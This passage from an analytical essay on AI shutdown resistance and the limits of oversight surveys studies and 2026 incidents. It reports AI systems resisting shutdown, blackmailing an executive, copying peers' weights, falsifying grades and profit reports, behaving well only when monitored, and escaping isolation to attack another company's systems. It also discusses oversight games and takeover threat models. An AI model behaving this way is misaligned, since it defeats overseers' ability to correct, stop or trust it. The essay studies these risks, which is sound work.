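Later work supports the view that the goal in the prompt causes much of the resistance. In Anthropic's best-known test, a model in a simulated company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models blackmailed the executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. In an extreme variant, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved his life.

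*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a March 2026 Google DeepMind study on the cause of results like these. The team found that the results came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the original goal. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme or sabotage something to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The team also noted that businesses almost never write such prompts.

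*SchemeArena* (2026) measured how often agents scheme, meaning that they pursue an objective covertly. The four models it compared schemed in about 22 to 32 per cent of cases without an explicit long-term goal and in 74 to 81 per cent with one. Scheming is a broader category than shutdown resistance, but it shows the same pattern.

These results are reassuring about an assistant that answers questions or does small jobs, but less so about the agents in the argument from growing capability, because anyone who wants an agent to finish a months-long project has to give it a long-term goal in some form. *SchemeArena* warns that more goal-directed agents might also infer such goals from much weaker cues.

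An agent may also prevent an intervention without touching the shutdown mechanism. *The Law of Stop* describes a case study in which financial agents facing dismissal for poor results faked profit reports, destroyed the data that would have exposed them, and denied it when confronted. The copying agent's false report to its engineer would be similar, and a test that only counts disabled shutdown mechanisms would miss both cases.

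### What a thousand runs without resistance prove

With its clarified instructions, the DeepMind team saw no resistance in 1,000 runs. This doesn't show that the model never resists. Suppose that it resists with probability *p* in each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no resistance in *n* runs is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

We can ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. If we call a result surprising when it has a chance of less than 5 per cent, we solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the answer is about

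*p* = 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence.

| Runs without resistance | Resistance rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If 0.3 per cent of agents resist being stopped, a company that stops 10,000 agents a day would see about 30 of them resist every day. If one successful act of resistance could do great harm, even 30,000 runs without resistance might not be enough to show that the agents are safe.

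The limit also applies only to the situation that the researchers tested, which was Gemini 2.5 Pro with those instructions and that series of maths problems. Adding runs doesn't extend it to another task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that resistance could reappear in a modified version of their environment. An overseer who wants to predict how a future agent will behave on a future job would probably learn more from a hundred runs in each of ten situations than from a thousand in one.

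### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In tests like Palisade's, this may make the model more likely to resist shutdown, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being watched. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was a trick, or that the real puzzle was to finish the maths problems in spite of it.

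The DeepMind team used Gemini itself to classify this reasoning, and people checked a sample of the results. Among the runs in which the model didn't comply, this suspicion appeared in 33 per cent when it had received no instruction about shutdown and in 89 per cent when it had received the simple warning.

| | Complied | Did not comply, suspected a puzzle | Did not comply, no such suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
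| No instruction about shutdown | 70 | about 307 | about 623 |
| Simple warning | 840 | about 142 | about 18 |

The warning therefore removed nearly all the non-compliance in runs where the model treated the shutdown as real. Most of the remaining non-compliance came from runs in which the model wrote that it might be playing a game. If it meant what it wrote, it would have resisted a real engineer who gave the same warning less often than the 16 per cent seen in the test. But a model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of why it acts, and the model may also have suspected a game in some runs where it didn't say so.

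Test awareness can also hide resistance. In a 2026 study of models that protect other models, some models graded another model honestly when they believed people were monitoring them but falsified the grades when they believed nobody was. Testers therefore can't correct for test awareness by adjusting every resistance rate in the same direction. They have to find out whether it raises or lowers the rate in each setting.

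### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, reports results that are harder to explain by a conflict between a task and a shutdown. The researchers asked a model to evaluate another model's work or to manage files that included the other model's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. The researchers told the model what the two had done together, but did not tell it to protect the other model.

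All eight models in the study protected their peers to some extent. They inflated grades, disabled shutdown mechanisms, and copied a peer's weights to a different server. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with whom it had worked well in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. The behaviour was weaker towards uncooperative peers but didn't disappear. The researchers also ran the copying scenarios in software that companies use to build real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the weights there too.

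By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly in Kahn's account, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. Open refusal also obstructs the overseer, but unlike an inflated grade, it lets her know that the shutdown hasn't happened, so she can carry it out herself.

Models also resisted their own shutdown more often when they had a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials with a peer and in 1 per cent without one. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports larger effects in an experiment with four models. Adding information about a peer raised self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. A developer who had tested either model only without a peer would have concluded that it almost never resisted shutdown.

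A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the main effect in most scenarios but not its size. The rates were within 10 percentage points of the original ones for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, their results also differed from those they had published, possibly because Google had changed the model. The figure of 99.7 per cent may therefore no longer apply to the current Gemini 3 Flash.

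The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. Across four models, the employee got about as much protection as the AI peer had. This counts against the idea that models are loyal specifically to other AI systems. Potter and colleagues don't know why the models protect others. They list role-playing, imitation of the training data, a real motive to preserve others, and an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad as possible explanations. The result with human employees fits the last explanation well, though it doesn't rule out the others.

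### Shutdowns that agents carry out

Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford tried to remove the motive of finishing a task by asking their agents only to explore their surroundings. While exploring, the agents came across a mechanism for shutting down another agent. Etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that they sabotaged it in 38.3 per cent of runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4 per cent in control runs. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* adds that the agents used emotional language and spoke of murder.

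The rate of sabotage depended heavily on the circumstances. It was higher when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final. It was lower when the agent to be shut down was a stranger, when the setting made shutdown seem routine, and when the researchers forbade interference, although a ban didn't eliminate sabotage.

Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped the sabotage almost completely. Most deployed agents have a task, so 38.3 per cent is a poor estimate of how often sabotage would happen in an ordinary company, though it may be a better one for agents with nothing else to do. But sabotage rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown. That case matters for oversight because companies have begun to use agents to supervise other agents.

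If an overseer relies on an agent that sometimes spares the system it is supposed to stop, she has fewer ways to stop that system than she thinks. When the agent spares it, the system survives the attempted shutdown without having done anything itself. A switch that people operate directly avoids this problem.

### Does resistance rise with capability?

Thorstad judged that the three models that resisted most in Palisade's test were also the three most capable. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, told reporters that as models become more competent, they become better at achieving things in ways their developers don't intend. But models from different companies differ in how they were trained, which could affect how much they resist. Comparisons within one family of models avoid much of this problem.

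| Comparison | Behaviour | As size or reasoning increases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, five sizes from 2 to 397 billion weights | Protecting a peer | Falls, but unevenly |
| Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion weights | Scheming with a long-term goal | 81%, then 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, more reasoning | Protecting a peer | Rises |
| GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, more reasoning | Protecting a peer | Falls |
| Kimi K3, more reasoning | Protecting a peer | No consistent pattern |

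The Qwen3 figures come from *SchemeArena* and the others from the replication of the peer study. They don't show that resistance generally rises with capability. If anything, the larger Qwen3.5 models resisted less.

Small models can give misleading results, however. The smallest Qwen3.5 model looked up its history with the peer in only about 46 per cent of runs until the researchers added a reminder. Some of its apparent resistance may have been mistakes, since the data don't distinguish a model that copies the wrong file by accident from one that is protecting a peer. Larger models may also be better at noticing that they are in a test, in which case measured resistance would decline with size even if behaviour outside tests stayed the same.

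The comparison of reasoning levels makes clumsiness a less likely explanation for the misbehaviour of at least one larger model, Kimi K2.5. In 99 per cent of the runs in which it misbehaved, its reasoning included an acknowledgement of a conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead. The model could evidently distinguish an instruction from an accident, but still didn't comply.

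These tests mostly measure how willing a model is to resist when it has an easy way to do so. Its success against a real overseer would also depend on its means. If *w* is the probability that a system tries to prevent a shutdown, and *m* is the probability that it succeeds when it tries, the system withstands a fraction *wm* of attempted shutdowns.

| | Tries to resist | Succeeds when it tries | Withstands |
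|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Stronger model | 10% | 80% | 8% |

In this invented example, the stronger model is a quarter as willing to resist shutdown as the weaker one, yet it withstands twice as many shutdowns. A staged test with a switch within easy reach sets *m* close to 1 for both models, so the measured rates would be about 40 per cent for the weaker model and 10 per cent for the stronger one, and the problem would seem to be going away. A falling rate in such tests shows only that models are becoming less willing to resist.

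An Anthropic study shows that more capable models can be better at fighting opponents but less likely to fight them, although the opponents were other agents, not people. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers gave several agents conflicting instructions and no way to coordinate. The agents began to treat each other as obstacles and resorted to sabotage. More capable models were more effective in these conflicts. But Mythos 5, the strongest of the models the report names, settled 98 per cent of its conflicts by truce, whereas Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly used force.

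Some of those truces were less fair than they looked. Agents sometimes agreed to hold a tournament in which the losers would give way, and in several episodes a Mythos 5 agent proposed a scoring method that seemed neutral but favoured that agent. A researcher who counted only acts of force would have recorded this as an improvement.

Training can produce a similar shift from conspicuous misbehaviour to quieter kinds. The replication of the peer study tested OLMo-3-7B at three stages of training. The sum of its rates for four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. But the rate of copying a peer's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. This is one small model, so the pattern may not hold for others. Still, tests of whether resistance is falling have to measure the quiet kinds as well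 as the conspicuous ones.

### The incidents of 2026

In August 2026, Chin wrote that there was still no confirmed case of an AI system avoiding shutdown outside controlled research. But in several incidents that year, agents got past other human restrictions.

The largest incident took place between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. According to Inc. Russia, agents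 had spent days and weeks before the attack working together to find weaknesses in OpenAI's evaluation systems and sharing what they found.

The agents plainly treated their isolation as an obstacle, but it is much less clear whether they would also have withstood a shutdown. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers and then moved to contain them. The attack had ended a week earlier. OpenAI did not realize in time that there was something to stop, and even agents fully willing to accept shutdown would not have solved that problem.

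It is also harder to say what counts as successfully stopping agents that work in groups. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR has documented agents that gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit the group. Such agents don't fit the picture of a machine that puts its own survival first. But if the group is the optimizing system, the other members can continue the task after one is stopped, just as Flint's builders can continue the house after one of them is removed.

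Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure at the end of July. Three of its models had broken into real organizations during evaluations that people had set up wrongly, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It is less certain that these models overcame a restriction, because the restriction meant to contain them may not have been in place. A week later, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that a British safety evaluation had also found agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models taking unauthorized actions online.

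In September, OpenAI quickly stopped a training run in which an agent had got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company then paused other work with its most capable models. Later that month, it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI did not need a model's cooperation to pause the training or shelve the release.

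These incidents support the capability argument's claim about blocked paths, because agents found ways around network limits and isolation that people had deliberately imposed. The incidents offer little evidence about interventions on the AI system itself, such as stopping its process or retraining the model.

Even when evaluators successfully shut down an agent, activity it started may continue. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the agent may have started other programs, scheduled later tasks, or saved instructions that other agents will read after the shutdown. To stop all of it, the evaluators need reliable records of what each agent has started, kept where the agents can't alter them. Without complete records, they may have to interrupt unrelated work. A shutdown also affects only what the evaluators still control. It can't necessarily restore another organization's systems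 once an agent has changed them, or retrieve information the agent has already sent out.

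## What follows for oversight that works only while the overseer is stronger?

We can call oversight of an AI system *forced* if it works because the system can't prevent it, and *unopposed* if it works because the system doesn't try to. Suppose the engineer kills the copying agent. Her oversight was forced if the agent would have locked her out of her account but didn't know how, and unopposed if it knew how and left her account alone.

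Forced oversight stops working once the system is strong enough to prevent or undo the intervention. Unopposed oversight can continue past that point, because a system that isn't trying to defeat its overseer won't use extra strength against her. But it can still end if, for example, retraining changes the system's target or an agent like the one in the off-switch game becomes too confident to defer.

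But it is harder to verify that the agent wouldn't resist a shutdown than that the engineer could force one. She can check her ability to force one by finding out who has keys to the server room and hiring people to attack the off switch. Checking that the agent wouldn't resist requires knowing what it would do if it could win. It can't win while she is stronger, and if she stages an opportunity, it may recognize the test.

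Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* gives a historical example of the difficulty. In 458 BC, the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator during a military crisis. He could have held the office for six months, but he ended the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost considers the Roman dictator the closest historical analogue to a corrigible agent. But the dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. We can't tell from the resignation alone whether Cincinnatus would have given up power without that pressure.

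### When the overseer's lead runs out

An example with invented numbers shows how forced oversight expires. Suppose the overseer is 8 times as strong as the system at the tasks that decide whether an intervention succeeds. The system's strength doubles every 4 months and the overseer's every 12. After *t* months, the overseer's strength divided by the system's is

8 × 2^(*t*/12) / 2^(*t*/4) = 8 × 2^(−*t*/6)

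The lead halves every 6 months. It is 4 after 6 months and 2 after 12, and the two are level after 18.

More generally, if the overseer starts *R* times as strong, and the doubling times are *a* months for the system and *b* for the overseer, they are level after

log₂ *R* / (1/*a* − 1/*b*) months

If both double every 4 months, the denominator is zero and the overseer stays 8 times as strong, so they are never level. The table changes one assumption at a time.

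| Change to the example | Level after |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| The overseer starts 64 times as strong | 36 months |
| The system doubles every 8 months | 72 months |
| The overseer doubles every 6 months | 36 months |
| The overseer doubles every 4 months | Never |
| The system pauses for the first 6 months | 27 months |
| Both pause for the first 6 months | 24 months |

Growth rates matter more than the starting lead. Multiplying the overseer's starting lead by eight only doubles the time she stays ahead, while halving the system's growth rate quadruples it. A six-month pause in the system's development keeps her ahead nine months longer if she continues to improve during the pause, but only six months longer if she doesn't.

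The date is also very sensitive to errors. If the starting lead could be from 4 to 16, and the system's doubling time from 3 to 5 months, the system could draw level with the overseer after anywhere from 8 to 34 months.

The system also does not automatically win once it is as strong as the overseer. In the contest of pushes described earlier, an overseer with the weaker push could still win by cutting the system's engine. "Strength" in this example therefore has to include everything that affects the outcome, such as who can reach the switch first.

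### Why no published measure gives the ratio

METR estimates a model's task time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Researchers often describe progress in horizons by their doubling time, but that doubling time may not be a number that can go straight into the formula.

But a time horizon describes only the system. The overseer's strength depends on her staff, her access to the hardware, her AI tools and how quickly she notices a problem. A model can also get better at long software projects without improving as much at fooling an engineer or hiding a copy of itself.

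Even on relevant tasks, an agent with twice the time horizon wouldn't necessarily be twice as strong in a contest with its overseer. An agent may need only a few seconds to disable a shutdown script, while one that can work for a month still can't restart a server that has no power. To estimate the ratio of their strengths, we would need to measure the agent and the overseer in the same contest, and the ratio would probably differ between interventions.

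### What happens when the overseer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did put both sides on one scale, though only in games. A language model called the Guard tries to catch or stop another called the Houdini. Each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If their ratings are *E*_G and *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

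1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rise with general capability, and finally level off.

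They found this pattern in a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 can always bring the count to 6, 11, 16 and then 21, whatever the opponent does. Once a player knows this, more intelligence doesn't help. If shutting down an AI system were like this game and the overseer had the first move, she could keep winning long after the system became smarter than her.

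The four games meant to resemble oversight had no such simple solution.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Which role improves with capability | Predicted success with a 400-point gap in general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both, but Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both, but Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
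| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI from escaping | Mostly Guards | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is much worse than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Wargames, the Houdinis did about equally well at every level of capability, so the low figure is probably due more to the game being hard for Guards than to the capability gap.

Engels and colleagues predicted these percentages by assuming that skill would keep rising along the same straight lines. In the Backdoor Code games the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half the time against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

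The games also differ from real oversight. Prompts told the models to deceive, and in Wargames another model decided whether the AI had escaped. Chatbot Arena votes may partly reflect how much people like a model's style. The study is good evidence that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task, but poor evidence for any particular failure rate.

Engels and colleagues also consider an overseer that has to succeed repeatedly, using the same formula as for a series of test runs without resistance. Suppose there is a round of oversight every 4 months, each round fails with probability *p*, and one failure means permanent loss of control. If *p* is 10 per cent, the chance of still having control falls to half after about 26 months, and if *p* is 1 per cent, this takes about 23 years. Both figures assume that *p* stays constant, but a widening capability gap between the AI and its overseer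 would tend to raise it.

### Slowing the system down

Some people who work on AI want to preserve the overseer's lead by slowing development. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warn of development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. According to Fortune (2026), they also acknowledge that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately.

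The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz points out that they wanted the ability to slow down later and didn't ask for a slowdown now. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers build AI systems above a specified capability level.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September and called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

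His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of capable agents. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment. The pause example shows why it matters how the time is used, since the overseer got nine months instead of six by continuing to improve.

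Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The most common objection is that a company that slows down alone will lose out to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. Suppose one company lengthens its system's doubling time to 8 months, while a rival stays at 4. With the invented figures above, overseers at the slower company keep their lead for 72 months, but those at the rival lose theirs after 18. The slower company will have lost customers without protecting anyone from the rival's system.

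An agreement could solve this, but the two most important governments rejected Amodei's proposal. The newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that US President Donald Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's conditions make agreement with China harder. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips.

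Elon Musk endorsed the proposal but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would help prevent misuse by customers, but it would help overseers inside the companies much less. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation at OpenAI, so keeping the model unreleased wouldn't have prevented the attack.

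Others consider Amodei's approach too weak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Mowshowitz objects in his response, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and that even the safety practices it wants others to copy are inadequate.

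Slowing the system down only postpones the point at which it overtakes the overseer if it keeps gaining on her. If its strength doubles every 8 months instead of every 4, it still catches up eventually. For her oversight to keep working, she has to improve as quickly as the system, the system has to stop growing before it catches up, or the oversight has to stop depending on her being stronger.

### Giving the overseer AI assistance

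The overseer might keep up by using AI herself. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending people against badly built or misused AI. In the invented example, the overseer never loses her lead if such tools shorten her doubling time from 12 months to 4.

Paul Christiano's proposed method for training AI systems, *iterated amplification*, builds in this assistance. A person works with many copies of the current system, and this team trains the next one. The team has to remain more capable than the system it trains so that it can judge the system's work. Otherwise, the team might reward answers that look good but contain mistakes it can't find.

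Suppose a person working with many copies of an AI system is 3 times as strong as one copy, and each new system is 2.4 times as strong as the last. If the current system has strength 1, a team of strength 3 trains a system of strength 2.4. With copies of that system, the next team has strength 7.2 and trains a system of strength 5.76. The team stays 25 per cent stronger than the system it trains, however strong the systems become. But if each new system is 4 times as strong as the last, the first team has strength 3 and trains a system of strength 4, so the team is weaker from the first generation.

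The requirement therefore limits how much stronger each new system can be than the last, but not how strong systems eventually become. Meeting it depends on how well people can divide the work. A thousand copies can check a thousand pages of a program, but they may all miss a flaw that only someone who understands the whole program would notice.

Christiano intends the team to use its lead, rather than to overpower the system, to train one that wants to help people correct it. If he is right that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, later systems will also help people correct any drift in their own values. Oversight could then continue unopposed after the overseer is no longer stronger.

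He also warns about systems that accept correction only because it serves long-term values they share with the overseer. A slight difference in those values could make such a system and its overseer adversaries. The overseer would then be relying on her strength again, perhaps without realizing it.

Engels and colleagues study a related arrangement, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. The table applies their formula to a final system that is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. It assumes that the overseer and the system it oversees each gain one point of skill in their role for each point of general capability. It compares a game that is even between equally capable models with one that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage.

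| Number of steps | Success in the even game | Success with an advantage for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

Intermediate overseers help only if each one has an advantage over an equally capable opponent. Without that advantage, every extra step adds another chance to fail. Even with it, more than four steps reduce the chance of success. The calculation also assumes that failures at each step are independent, but real overseers trained in similar ways may miss the same things.

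AI assistants may also be unreliable when the system they are watching is another AI, as in the peer-protection experiments. Suppose an overseer has a strength of 8, with 2 from people and 6 from AI assistants, and the system she oversees has a strength of 1. If the assistants stop helping her, the people are still ahead by 2 to 1, but if the assistants help the system instead, the people are behind by 2 to 7. The more her lead depends on AI assistants, the more she needs to know whether they will help when she intervenes.

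### Making safety independent of the contest

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* presents Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that designers should build a sufficiently advanced AI so that it and people never come into conflict. Before considering how to guard an off switch, designers should ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist.

The argument starts from the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. If a system looks for ways to reach the internet, its designers can't list every route it might find. Arbital describes a hypothetical disconnected computer that sends mobile-phone signals by controlling how it accesses its memory. The designers would do better to build a system that doesn't search for a way out.

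To apply the principle, designers can ask whether the AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful. If it would, it is safe now only because it is weak, and it will stop being safe if it grows strong enough. Nobody can run this test, but asking the question may reveal that a design relies on the AI being unable to do something.

Arbital still recommends physical barriers as a fallback, like the containment building around a nuclear reactor. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system turns out to oppose its overseers, and the barriers fail against 5 per cent of such systems. The chance of an escape is then 0.5 per cent, but it rises to 10 per cent if the system later becomes able to defeat any barrier. From that point, safety depends on whether the system opposes its overseers.

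The main objection is that nobody knows how to follow the principle reliably. Arbital calls this a major open problem because, after each attempt to stop a system from resisting, the problem tends to reappear in another form, as it did when an agent was compensated for shutdown. Preventing the AI from thinking about the button also seems difficult, since an accurate picture of the world includes it.

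Yudkowsky (2017), in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, therefore suggests the more modest aim of an AI that leaves safety measures alone and has no incentive to change how they work. An AI with an incentive to protect its off switch might act on its own idea of what the switch should do. But indifference isn't enough if the AI rewrites its own code. It might leave out a safety routine that doesn't serve its goals, so it needs a reason to keep the routine.

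Even if designers succeeded, they would still have to verify that they had. A way to examine a system's aims directly would help a great deal. Amodei lists progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, among the uses of a slowdown. Someone who doubts that researchers can settle this in time has a good reason to keep investing in barriers, even though they will eventually stop working.

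### Knowing when to intervene

Suppose the designers succeed, and a much more capable system never resists. People can stop it whenever they choose, but they also have to know when they should. Even a system that tries to follow its mandate can make mistakes that people don't recognize. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* examines this problem through a hypothetical case in which such a system has official authority over some area of public policy.

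People can oversee experts who know more than they do, as legislators do with central banks. With help from staff economists, legislators can check whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. If the bank is secretive, legislators can partly make up for it by asking tough questions or threatening to dismiss its leaders.

Rost argues that these checks would start to fail together if the experts were far beyond anyone's understanding, because each check depends on someone being able to judge the experts' performance. Suppose each of three checks misses one serious mistake in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same mistake only once in a thousand. If they always miss the same mistakes, the second and third checks add nothing, and one mistake in ten gets through.

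People might also lose control without the system resisting them. Legislatures that saw it perform well in one area might give it responsibility for another, and then another. Each decision could be democratic, but people might end up unable to manage without the system. They would still have the legal power to switch it off, but doing so would harm them more as their dependence grew.

Oversight that works only because the AI does not oppose it also faces a philosophical objection. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if somebody has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. By this standard, people would be unfree under a system that could overpower them but always chose to obey. Even if a sufficiently reliable disposition to obey counts as a check, people would have to rely on it without being able to enforce it, which is what Pettit objects to.

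Rost's example defines the system as far beyond human understanding, so a critic could say that the conclusion that people can't oversee it is built in. Rost replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely meet the standard of accountability. This shows that the standards can be met, but the bleak result still applies only to a system with such an extreme advantage, and it doesn't establish how large a gap people can manage.

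The answer probably depends on the job. Rost suggests restricting such systems to areas where people can judge them by results, and having several systems check each other. An engineer can count the copied records in the morning even if she doesn't know how the agent chose its route. But if the agent were planning a country's energy supply for the next fifty years, she might not see the result until decades after she had to decide whether to stop it.
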